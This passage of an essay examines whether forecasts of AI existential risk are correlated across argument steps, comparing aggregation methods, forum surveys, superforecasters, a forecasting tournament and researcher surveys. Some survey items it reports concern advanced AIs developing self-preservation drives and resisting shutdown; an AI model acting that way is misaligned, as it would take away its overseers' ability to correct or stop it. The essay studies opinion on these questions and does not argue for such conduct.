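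Suppose an argument has two steps, and one forecaster gives each step 70 percent while another gives each 30 percent. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 49 and 9 percent, which average to 29 percent. If the answer for each step is instead drawn at random from either forecaster, the products average 25 percent. Whether the intact figure of 29 percent or the scrambled figure of 25 percent is better depends on why the answers correlate.

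If each of two steps really has a 50 percent probability regardless of the other, the probability of both is 25 percent. When one forecaster is too gloomy and the other too cheerful, mixing their answers gives this result, because half of the pairs combine a gloomy answer with a cheerful one and the errors cancel out. Suppose instead that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, that each step has a 70 percent probability if it is hard and 30 percent if it is easy, and that one forecaster is sure it is hard and the other is sure it is easy. The probability of both steps is then 29 percent. If the first step comes true, alignment is probably hard, which raises the probability of the second step to 58 percent. Mixing discards this information. Over six steps, multiplying each forecaster's own answers and averaging the results would give 5.9 percent, while mixing answers across forecasters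 would give 1.6 percent.

Mixing forecasters' estimates can also combine numbers that rest on different assumptions. The first anonymous reviewer's 90 percent for disempowerment may assume that failures have slipped past many warnings, which the reviewer considers unlikely. Multiplying it by Lifland's 90 percent for high-impact failures produces a forecast that neither of them holds.

### Aida and Bjorn

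A reader of Bates's essay made the same objection with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives each of six steps a 10 percent chance, which makes the overall probability one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99 percent, which makes it 94 percent. The reader pointed out that one way of combining the two forecasts gives 47 percent and another gives 0.4 percent.

The 47 percent is the ordinary (arithmetic) average of the two totals. The 0.4 percent is the geometric mean of their odds, found by averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability. Mixing the steps is a separate choice from the kind of average, and it lowers both figures.

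| | Each person's answers kept together | Answers mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The reader thought Aida and Bjorn must disagree about something underlying all six steps, since six separate disagreements would be unlikely to all go the same way. If Bjorn was wrong about the first step, people should also trust his other five answers less. Bates preferred 0.4 percent as a summary, because the arithmetic mean treats Aida's one in a million as if it were roughly 1 percent. But Bates thought either figure could mislead, and people should look at the whole spread of estimates.

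There are good cases for both averages. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities when someone hears 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another and has no idea whom to trust. That gives 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2. Another of Bates's readers made a similar point with coins. Suppose a bet pays only if two coins both land heads. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 2 percent of the time or one that does so 98 percent of the time. The probability of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 percent, and a person who makes many such bets will win about 25 percent of them. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9 percent.

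The geometric mean does better than the arithmetic mean when people have gathered different evidence. In *Geometric Pooling*, the philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who start with the same opinions about a coin. One then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, which suggests a fair coin. But the arithmetic mean of their opinions about the coin's bias implies that it probably favours either heads or tails quite strongly. The geometric mean gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, so it correctly suggests a fair coin but reflects only half the evidence. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities works well for the simpler question of whether the next toss will land heads.

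Results from ordinary forecasts slightly favour the geometric mean. On 856 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, a weighted geometric mean of the odds had an average error score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the weighted arithmetic mean. But Carlsmith's reviewers had all read the same report, so much of their disagreement is probably about how to interpret its arguments. That makes them more like rival experts than the two coin-watchers.

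The arithmetic mean is more useful for measuring correlation. Mixing different forecasters' answers does not change the geometric mean of the probabilities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts, and the average sum is the same whoever supplies each part. Mixing does change the geometric mean of the odds, but mainly when some of the products are large.

### Forty-two forum readers

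Bates recruited respondents through two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Of the 42 respondents, 14 called themselves at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that someone builds advanced AI, so it had no timelines step. It instead had a step in which nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic.

The experts were more worried than the whole group, and the difference was largest for disempowerment, where they averaged 76 percent compared with 57 for all respondents. On every other step the two averages were within seven percentage points, and on incentives the experts' was slightly lower. Multiplying each group's averages across the steps gives 18.7 percent for all respondents and 29.6 percent for the experts. Substituting only the experts' figure for disempowerment raises the 18.7 to 24.9, which accounts for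 a little over half of the difference. Bates therefore exaggerates in attributing almost all of the experts' greater concern to disempowerment. Still, if the experts were simply gloomier people, the difference should be spread more evenly across the steps.

After the reader who invented Aida and Bjorn suggested that respondents' answers might be correlated, Bates published the correlations. More were statistically significant than chance would produce, and most of the significant ones involved the alignment step. Positive correlations also outnumbered negative ones, which Bates took as some evidence for a "general factor of optimism". Bates did not think the correlations were strong enough to change the results much, and the reader was reassured that they were smaller than expected.

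A general mood should affect every pair of estimates, so correlations that cluster around alignment fit a shared driver better. But the clustering could also come from differences in definition, since Bates noticed that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant. Someone who takes the word to mean a very demanding standard may call alignment hard and then answer the next few questions with that standard in mind. Their estimates may then differ from other people's on several steps even if they all agree about what will happen.

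Another reader proposed the scrambling test, and Bates ran it.

| | Each person's answers kept together | Answers mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the two columns would not match perfectly even without correlation. Bates concluded that mixing might be lowering the result by about half, which did not seem obviously negligible or large enough to clearly invalidate the method. The arithmetic means support that estimate, since they differ by a factor of 1.8, close to the factor of two among Carlsmith's reviewers.

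The table also shows that the essay's low headline figure of 1.6 percent comes mainly from using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean, which lowers the risk from 17.3 to 2.3 percent. Mixing then lowers it to 1.6, so a critic who accepts the geometric mean but objects to mixing would still get 2.3 percent. Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize in a 2023 contest, with the caveat that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

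Respondents also estimated the total risk directly. Their average was 23.2 percent, fairly close to the 18.7 percent from multiplying the steps. Bates takes this as a sign that the answers are internally consistent. But the two totals would also be close if Heninger's suspicion were correct, since people who start with a total in mind can choose figures for the steps that roughly fit it.

### Superforecasters

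Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put Carlsmith's questions to 21 superforecasters, who first answered alone. They then discussed the questions, and others joined them. Carlsmith gives the group's final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
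| Timelines | 65% | 80% | +0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | +0.8 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | +0.7 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | −1.7 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | −2.5 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | −3.3 |

Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters think powerful AI is more likely, more desirable to build and harder to align, but they are much more confident that people will contain the damage. If they differed from him only in mood, or in their willingness to write high percentages, all six differences would have the same sign. Optimism could explain five of the six, since a cheerful person might well expect AI to arrive soon, prove useful and cause no disaster, but it does not explain why they think alignment is harder.

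Medians are little help in measuring correlation across people, however, because a group with ten people who are gloomy about every step and ten who are cheerful about every step would have moderate medians throughout. The individual estimates from the first round are public, and 20 of the 21 superforecasters gave a figure for every step. As a group they already differed from Carlsmith in the same way, higher on the first three steps and lower on the last three, but only three of the 20 individuals showed that pattern.

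The medians are least informative for the last step, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Eleven people put the probability at 75 percent or more, seven at 20 percent or less, and two at 50 percent. The median was 20 percent among the ten whom Good Judgment counted as AI experts and about 97 percent among the other ten. Carlsmith regards this step as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

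The correlations for the 20 superforecasters, from the same kind of arithmetic as before, look very different from the reviewers'.

| Pair of steps | Nine reviewers | Twenty superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Incentives and high-impact failures | 0.63 | −0.35 |
| Timelines and catastrophe | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| Timelines and disempowerment | 0.54 | −0.11 |
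| Timelines and alignment difficulty | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Incentives and disempowerment | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| Incentives and alignment difficulty | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alignment difficulty and high-impact failures | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| High-impact failures and catastrophe | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| High-impact failures and disempowerment | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Disempowerment and catastrophe | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Alignment difficulty and catastrophe | 0.14 | −0.15 |
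| Timelines and high-impact failures | −0.15 | 0.22 |
| Incentives and catastrophe | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| Timelines and incentives | −0.43 | −0.14 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.01** |

Six of the superforecasters' correlations are positive and nine are negative, and none is large enough to rule out chance. The average correlation is also about zero when calculated from ranks instead of percentages. Knowing that a superforecaster is more worried than others about one step barely helps predict their answers to the rest.

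In the scrambling test, the superforecasters' own products average 1.5 percent and the scrambled products average 0.9 percent. This difference depends on one person, who gave 85, 95, 100, 100, 20 and 99 percent for the steps. Without that person, both averages are about 0.7 percent. The test is therefore a poor guide to how common correlated estimates are, because one person with high estimates on nearly every step can produce the whole gap.

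Some of the superforecasters may have misunderstood the questions, which could hide a real correlation. One gave 7, 5 and 6 percent for the last three steps and a total of 5 percent, although the estimates for all six steps multiply to less than 0.01 percent. Another gave a total of 15 percent, although the steps multiply to 0.4 percent. They may have answered the later questions without assuming that the earlier steps had come true, or included other routes to catastrophe in their totals.

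The difference between the two groups could also be partly luck. There were only nine reviewers, so their average correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, and the true figure could be close to zero. The superforecasters' average is more precise. If their answers were as strongly correlated as the reviewers' seem to be, a sample of 20 would probably have revealed it, unless misunderstandings were common.

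The pattern Heninger suspected is real in some groups but far from universal, and it is mostly too weak for one answer to predict the others. This variation between groups is a problem for explanations that have nothing to do with AI, because superforecasters also differ in temperament and in how readily they write 95 percent. Their practice with probabilities may reduce the effect of these differences, though. If the variation between groups is genuine, the correlation probably comes from something people acquire by following the debate about AI, perhaps a theory of how alignment fails or a strong feeling about the technology.

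## Whether people who fear AI also fear other catastrophes

Carlsmith's questions are all about AI, so estimates of other dangers are needed to show whether a worried forecaster fears AI in particular or the future in general. The largest collection of such estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, forecast several kinds of catastrophe and tried to persuade one another.

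### How the tournament worked

The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, who planned the tournament with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Karger says participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from every field, where they compared reasons and could revise their forecasts. Later the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and at the end each team read other teams' conclusions.

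Everyone estimated the chance of human extinction (a population below 5,000) and of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered at least some of 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024.

The organisers reserved money to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 or 2030. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, so for distant dates participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned money for coming close. The institute calls this reciprocal scoring. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people with this incentive forecast short-range events about as well as people who earned money for accuracy, and better than people with neither incentive. Tournament participants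 also voted on which teammates had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

Karger and a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute give most of these medians for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% | 1.8 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 1.8 |
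| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.1 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 2.0 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | About 0 |

A gap of 2 means one group's odds are about seven times the other's. The AI figures come from AI experts and the nuclear figures from nuclear experts. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, about twice the chance they gave AI, but they thought nuclear weapons only a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction.

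### Fear of several catastrophes at once

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, predictions of risk were "highly correlated across topics". People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. The announcement gives no coefficients, so the correlation could be close to the 0.30 among Carlsmith's reviewers or much higher.

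The main tournament did not ask how likely a pathogen was to cause a catastrophe or extinction, because the funders worried that the discussion might spread dangerous information. The institute asked in a separate survey afterwards, which most participants answered once and without debate. The link between concern about AI and concern about biological risks presumably rests on that survey or on narrower biological questions, so it should be interpreted with some care.

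This looks like the general outlook that Heninger suspected, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there are other possible explanations. Participants may disagree about how fragile the world is, for instance about how well governments coordinate. Or they may disagree mainly about AI. If better AI makes it easier to build a biological weapon or start a nuclear war, a single belief about AI will raise all three estimates. Karger accepts that some people may simply be too gloomy and others too cheerful, and thinks it is impossible to distinguish this from a belief that the risks are linked.

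The tournament's results allow a partial test of whether general pessimism explains the estimates, because neither weak institutions nor AI can cause a natural catastrophe such as an asteroid impact. Experts thought extinction from AI and from nuclear war were each seven or eight times as likely as superforecasters did, yet the two groups gave almost the same probability for extinction from natural causes. Karger had thought experts might be more worried about everything, and took this result as evidence that they were not.

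The table is weaker evidence about individuals, because the AI experts and the nuclear experts were different people, so it does not show that anyone was gloomy about both subjects. People who worry about a danger may simply be more likely to study it. Forecasters can also estimate asteroid risk from the long record of past impacts, which leaves little room for mood to affect their answers. The correlation between each person's estimates for AI and for natural causes would be more informative. If it were nearly as high as the correlation between AI and nuclear war, a belief about institutions could hardly be the main explanation.

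The philosopher Toby Ord fears some catastrophes far more than superforecasters do, but not others. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which helped to prompt the tournament, gives personal estimates of existential catastrophe over about a century. The estimate for AI is 10 percent, or 26 times the superforecasters' median for extinction. For engineered pathogens it is 3.3 percent, or 330 times theirs. But for nuclear war it is 0.1 percent, only 1.4 times theirs, and for natural causes it is about twice theirs. Ord's definition is broader than extinction and the period is 20 years longer, so all the estimates should be somewhat higher. These differences cannot explain why one estimate is higher by a factor of 330 and another by 1.4, and neither can general pessimism, which would have extended to nuclear war.

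### Who took part

The correlation could also come from how the organisers recruited participants. They wrote to laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked their professional networks to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Among those who took part, 42 percent of the experts but only 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting. Members of that movement often regard AI and engineered pandemics as urgent problems.

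Combining two such groups can create a correlation that exists in neither. Suppose that half of the participants come from a community that worries about both AI and pathogens, half do not, and estimates for the two risks are uncorrelated within each half. If the averages of the two halves differ by one within-group standard deviation on both questions, the correlation in the combined group is 0.2. If they differ by two, it is 0.5. The simplest check is to calculate the correlation separately for superforecasters and for experts, or for people with and without ties to the movement.

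Recruitment explains the link between AI and pathogens better than the link with nuclear war. The experts' estimate for nuclear extinction was 0.55 percent, more than five times Ord's figure for a broader kind of disaster. A reader of the institute's announcement had expected effective altruists to give low estimates, as Ord does. Recruitment also doesn't explain why members of one community share several fears. They may have read the same arguments, or people with a certain temperament may be more likely to join.

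Three superforecasters also told Karger that they declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks negligible. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general. During the tournament, 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out. One commenter suspected that the experts who signed up were unusually open to strange ideas, which would make personality part of the explanation.

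### Two percent or one in 30 million

Differences in how people use numbers would produce the same correlation without any difference in belief. Two people might both think that extinction from AI, a pandemic or a nuclear war is extremely unlikely, but one writes 1 percent for each and the other writes one in a million. Their answers about any one of these risks would correlate perfectly with their answers about the others, though they may not disagree about anything.

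The organisers tested whether the way they asked for a probability would change people's answers, and the size of the effect surprised them. They asked several hundred members of the public, recruited through the survey website Prolific, to estimate the same extinction risks by 2100. The median answers were 2 percent for AI and 5 percent for all causes, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. They later asked the same people for odds instead of percentages and showed them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with known probabilities. The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for all causes, which is 600,000 and 750,000 times lower. By comparison, experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on AI extinction.

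The new answers are not necessarily better. When the researchers removed the least likely examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They apparently meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, whatever the list contained. Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15 percent.

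Examples can also improve an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After learning that the chance of dying from lightning is around one in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the estimate to one in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at about one in 50,000.

Readers of the announcement argued about whether the odds format or the examples had lowered the public's estimates, since the survey changed both together. One reader thought that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so they give a tiny number when asked for "one in" odds. Another blamed the examples and suggested asking for odds alongside ordinary events, such as a die landing on five. Nobody had yet tried either version on the tournament's participants. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on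 them, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The estimates for natural causes partly support this, because experts who were unwilling to write very small numbers would not have given 0.004 percent.

Even modest differences in how people use numbers to express probabilities would affect the correlation between their estimates of different risks. Researchers who report such a correlation should therefore also ask about unlikely events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning, and check how much of the correlation remains among people who answer those questions similarly.

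### Assuming that powerful AI arrives

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that certain kinds of AI existed by 2070. This comes close to the test in which forecasters all make the same assumption about a shared driver, in this case how powerful AI will become. The gap between the groups should shrink if they disagree about how powerful AI will become, but not if one group is just gloomier.

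Hadshar gives the medians for 78 superforecasters and for 21 to 23 AI experts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change in the world. Explosive growth means a year in which world economic output exceeds its previous record by more than 15 percent.

| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
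| Extinction caused by AI by 2100, nothing assumed | 2% | 0.225% | 2.2 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 1.8 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 0.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming explosive growth by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 1.1 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming explosive growth by 2070 | 5% | 3% | 0.5 |

Assuming explosive growth halves the gap, and extending the period to 2200 halves it again. In the tournament, experts had given such growth a 25 percent chance of happening before 2100, while superforecasters had given it 2 or 3 percent, one of their widest disagreements on anything other than risk. So a good part of the dispute about extinction seems to be about how fast AI will change the economy, and another part about how soon the danger comes.

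The later questions asked about "human extinction" without saying that AI had to cause it. If participants counted every cause, the right comparison is with the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, which were 6 and 1 percent and already only 1.8 apart. In that case, assuming AGI doesn't change the gap, but assuming explosive growth still narrows it to 1.1. The wording was the same for 2100 and 2200, so this doesn't affect the narrowing between those dates.

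### Agreement about the near future

Karger and colleagues compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. The two groups disagreed enormously about extinction, but their median forecasts for the next few years differed on few questions.

A halo effect should have produced a larger difference, because the worried group would have expected more from the next benchmark result or the next expensive training run. Over longer periods, experts did expect somewhat faster progress than superforecasters. Their median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, compared with 2060 for superforecasters, and they expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, compared with 2050. These differences are small compared with the eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk.

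The agreement is also one of the observations behind a less flattering explanation. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, ask why four months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, barely moved either side. They find this puzzling if participants were sifting evidence about the distant future as ideal reasoners would. It is less puzzling if people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely as the danger of an embarrassing result receded. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and that these people also overestimated the long-range AI forecasts of others. (The Forecasting Research Institute later arranged a shorter debate, about AI risk alone, among 22 people who were even further apart, at 20 percent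 against 0.12.)

Forecasts that diverge only at long range need no such explanation. Suppose one person expects some measure of AI's influence to grow by 2 percent a year and another expects 10 percent. After two years their predictions differ by 16 percent, which is easy to miss among other disagreements. By 2100 they differ by a factor of about 360. Karger made a similar point in the interview, saying that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its beginning. Two people reasoning honestly from different theories of what AI will do to the world can therefore agree about 2024 and be far apart on 2100.

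Part of the pattern may also come from the selection method. The comparison of thirds defines the most worried people by their long-range forecasts, so those forecasts are bound to be extreme. A lack of feedback cannot by itself explain the disagreement, because the two groups agreed about extinction by asteroid, and nobody will score those forecasts either. If people do search for confirmation, they seem to need a subject on which the evidence can be read in more than one way.

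The overestimates of other people's forecasts are harder to explain by a difference in worldview alone. Participants earned money for predicting those forecasts well, so even someone who exaggerated the risk for effect had no reason to misjudge what others thought. The error therefore suggests that the strong proponents were sincere. They could have looked for confirmation, since a person who has seen mostly supporting arguments will expect others to find them convincing. But they could also have had colleagues who were nearly all worried about AI and assumed they were typical, a mistake that doesn't require any wish to believe it.

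People who were good at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent overall and 0.088 percent for those in the top fifth by this measure. Among AI experts, it was 3 percent overall and 0.24 percent for those in the top fifth, of whom there were only five. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern for risks from every source. This could mean that better judges see less danger, but superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts together. Anyone who assumes that others roughly share their opinion will also score well if that opinion is close to the median, whether or not the median is right.

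An experiment could separate the two accounts more cleanly than the tournament did. Researchers could choose obscure questions about AI that they already know the answers to, then tell half the forecasters that they will see the results the next day and the other half that they never will. The questions would be equally hard for both halves, so different worldviews would affect both alike. If worried and unworried forecasters disagreed more when they expected no results, the lack of expected feedback would explain the difference.

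### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than the public. Individual forecasters, however, were no more accurate than rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends.

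Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

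Experts, the more worried group, were less wrong than superforecasters about AI but more wrong about clean technology, which both groups expected to improve faster than it did. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. So the group that gave higher risks of catastrophe was also more hopeful about climate technology. General pessimism would not explain that combination, though an expectation that technology changes quickly might. However, as with the risks, the experts on each subject were different people, and specialists may expect a lot from their own field.

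Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk, from AI or anything else. Vavova's pessimist, who wonders whether temperament has distorted their judgment, could have treated a poor record on other subjects as independent evidence that it had. The tournament gives neither pessimists nor optimists such evidence. It could hardly have done so, because the most and least worried participants made short-range forecasts too similar for events to show which side was right. Many of the questions also concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, so participants could score well just by being cautious.

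The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and participants disagree more sharply on some of these. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent.

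## Surveys of who is worried about AI

The tournament revealed little about worried forecasters' personalities or their other beliefs about AI. AI researchers and members of the public have answered survey questions about both, and about their jobs. Most of these surveys use agreement scales or one broad question about the future, so they relate only indirectly to the steps of Carlsmith's argument.

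### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

Respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

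Much of this correlation would appear if people had a coherent view of AI. A machine without goals has no reason to resist being turned off, so anyone who believes AI will lack goals should also believe it won't resist. But two of the statements, that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned, are nearly the conclusion itself. They would correlate with the others whether people reasoned their way to the conclusion or started from it.

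The averages for each profession are more informative.

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
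| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry staff were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, yet they defended safety work slightly more than the safety researchers did. If the groups were hostile to each other, industry staff would probably dismiss that work. The safety researchers had the most faith in existing methods, which would be odd for people who expect things in general to go badly.

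The tool-or-agent question does not explain the disagreement very well either. The groups differ by less than 0.4 on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but by about 1.5 on whether people can turn the machines off. The safety researchers may be more worried about people's ability to respond than about the machines' motives, or an overall impression of danger may affect some answers more than others. The sample is too small to tell, since the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh and so apparently come from seven people. Field also recruited most of them through the fellowship that supported the survey.

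### Who misunderstands AI?

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

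Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. However, people who already worry have more reason to read about safety, and a few professional safety researchers could produce part of a correlation this small. Each participant in the survey also read one of four texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of Field's explanation, but the result doesn't support it.

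In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), 55 percent of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Field's most worried respondents did know slightly less about machine learning. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found the opposite pattern. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree that people should take extinction risk seriously, and tended to expect AI to overtake humans sooner. These students too had chosen what to study, so the class may not explain their views.

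### Great benefits and great harms

If people worry about AI because they dislike it, those who expect more harm from it should expect less benefit, a pattern laboratory studies have found for other technologies. If they worry because they believe AI will be extremely powerful, those who expect great harm should also expect great benefit.

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Sixty-eight percent gave good outcomes a higher total probability than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among net pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes.

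People who simply liked or disliked AI would probably have put nearly all the probability at one end. The overlap is more striking because the answers had to add up to 100, so each point given to catastrophe left one less for everything else. Optimism still made a difference, since based on the published shares, about 78 percent of respondents who were not net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5 percent. But 5 percent is a low threshold, the sort of number people write when they don't want to rule something out.

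Differences by region fit better with a belief that the technology will be powerful. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than the others. Their median probability for extremely good outcomes was 15 percent, compared with 10 percent for North Americans. On a separate question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, their median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for North Americans and Europeans. These are group medians, so the hopeful respondents and the fearful ones may have been different people.

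The same problem affects *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), which surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Fifty-one percent said AGI is inevitable. About 5 percent of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Those who said AGI is inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Both answers were therefore more common in the same group, but the few who named existential risk or alignment are not necessarily among those who want faster development.

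The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines that outperform humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that the result would be extremely bad. Their median forecasts of the year's scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, so their pessimism had not made them underestimate the technology.

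The best data on individuals come from Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*. Bao asked 2,199 AI scientists in the United States how likely AI was to bring various benefits, such as better health and a stronger economy, and various harms, such as lost jobs and threats to liberty. Expected harm explained less than 1 percent of the variation in expected benefit. The largest group, 41 percent, expected a lot of both. Another 23 percent expected mainly benefits and 21 percent mainly harms. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a later version of the analysis, in which only about 10 percent expected mainly harms but 41 percent still expected both.

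Liking or disliking AI could strongly affect people's ratings even if the correlation between their harm and benefit ratings is near zero. Dislike raises harm ratings and lowers benefit ratings, but a habit of giving high ratings raises both, so the two effects on the correlation could cancel out. Bao's regressions suggest that something like this happens. The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations a rating moves when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

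| Characteristic | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative on social issues | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Conservative on economic issues | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Thinks scientists know best what is good for the public | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Follows political news | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Follows science news | +0.07 | +0.06 |

The first three characteristics shift expected harm and expected benefit in opposite directions, as a general attitude to technology would. Following science news raises both. These effects are all small, and together all the factors Bao measured explained only 10 percent of the variation in expected harm and 12 percent in expected benefit. None of the listed harms involved losing control of AI, so the results may not apply to expectations of extinction.

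### Extinction and present harms

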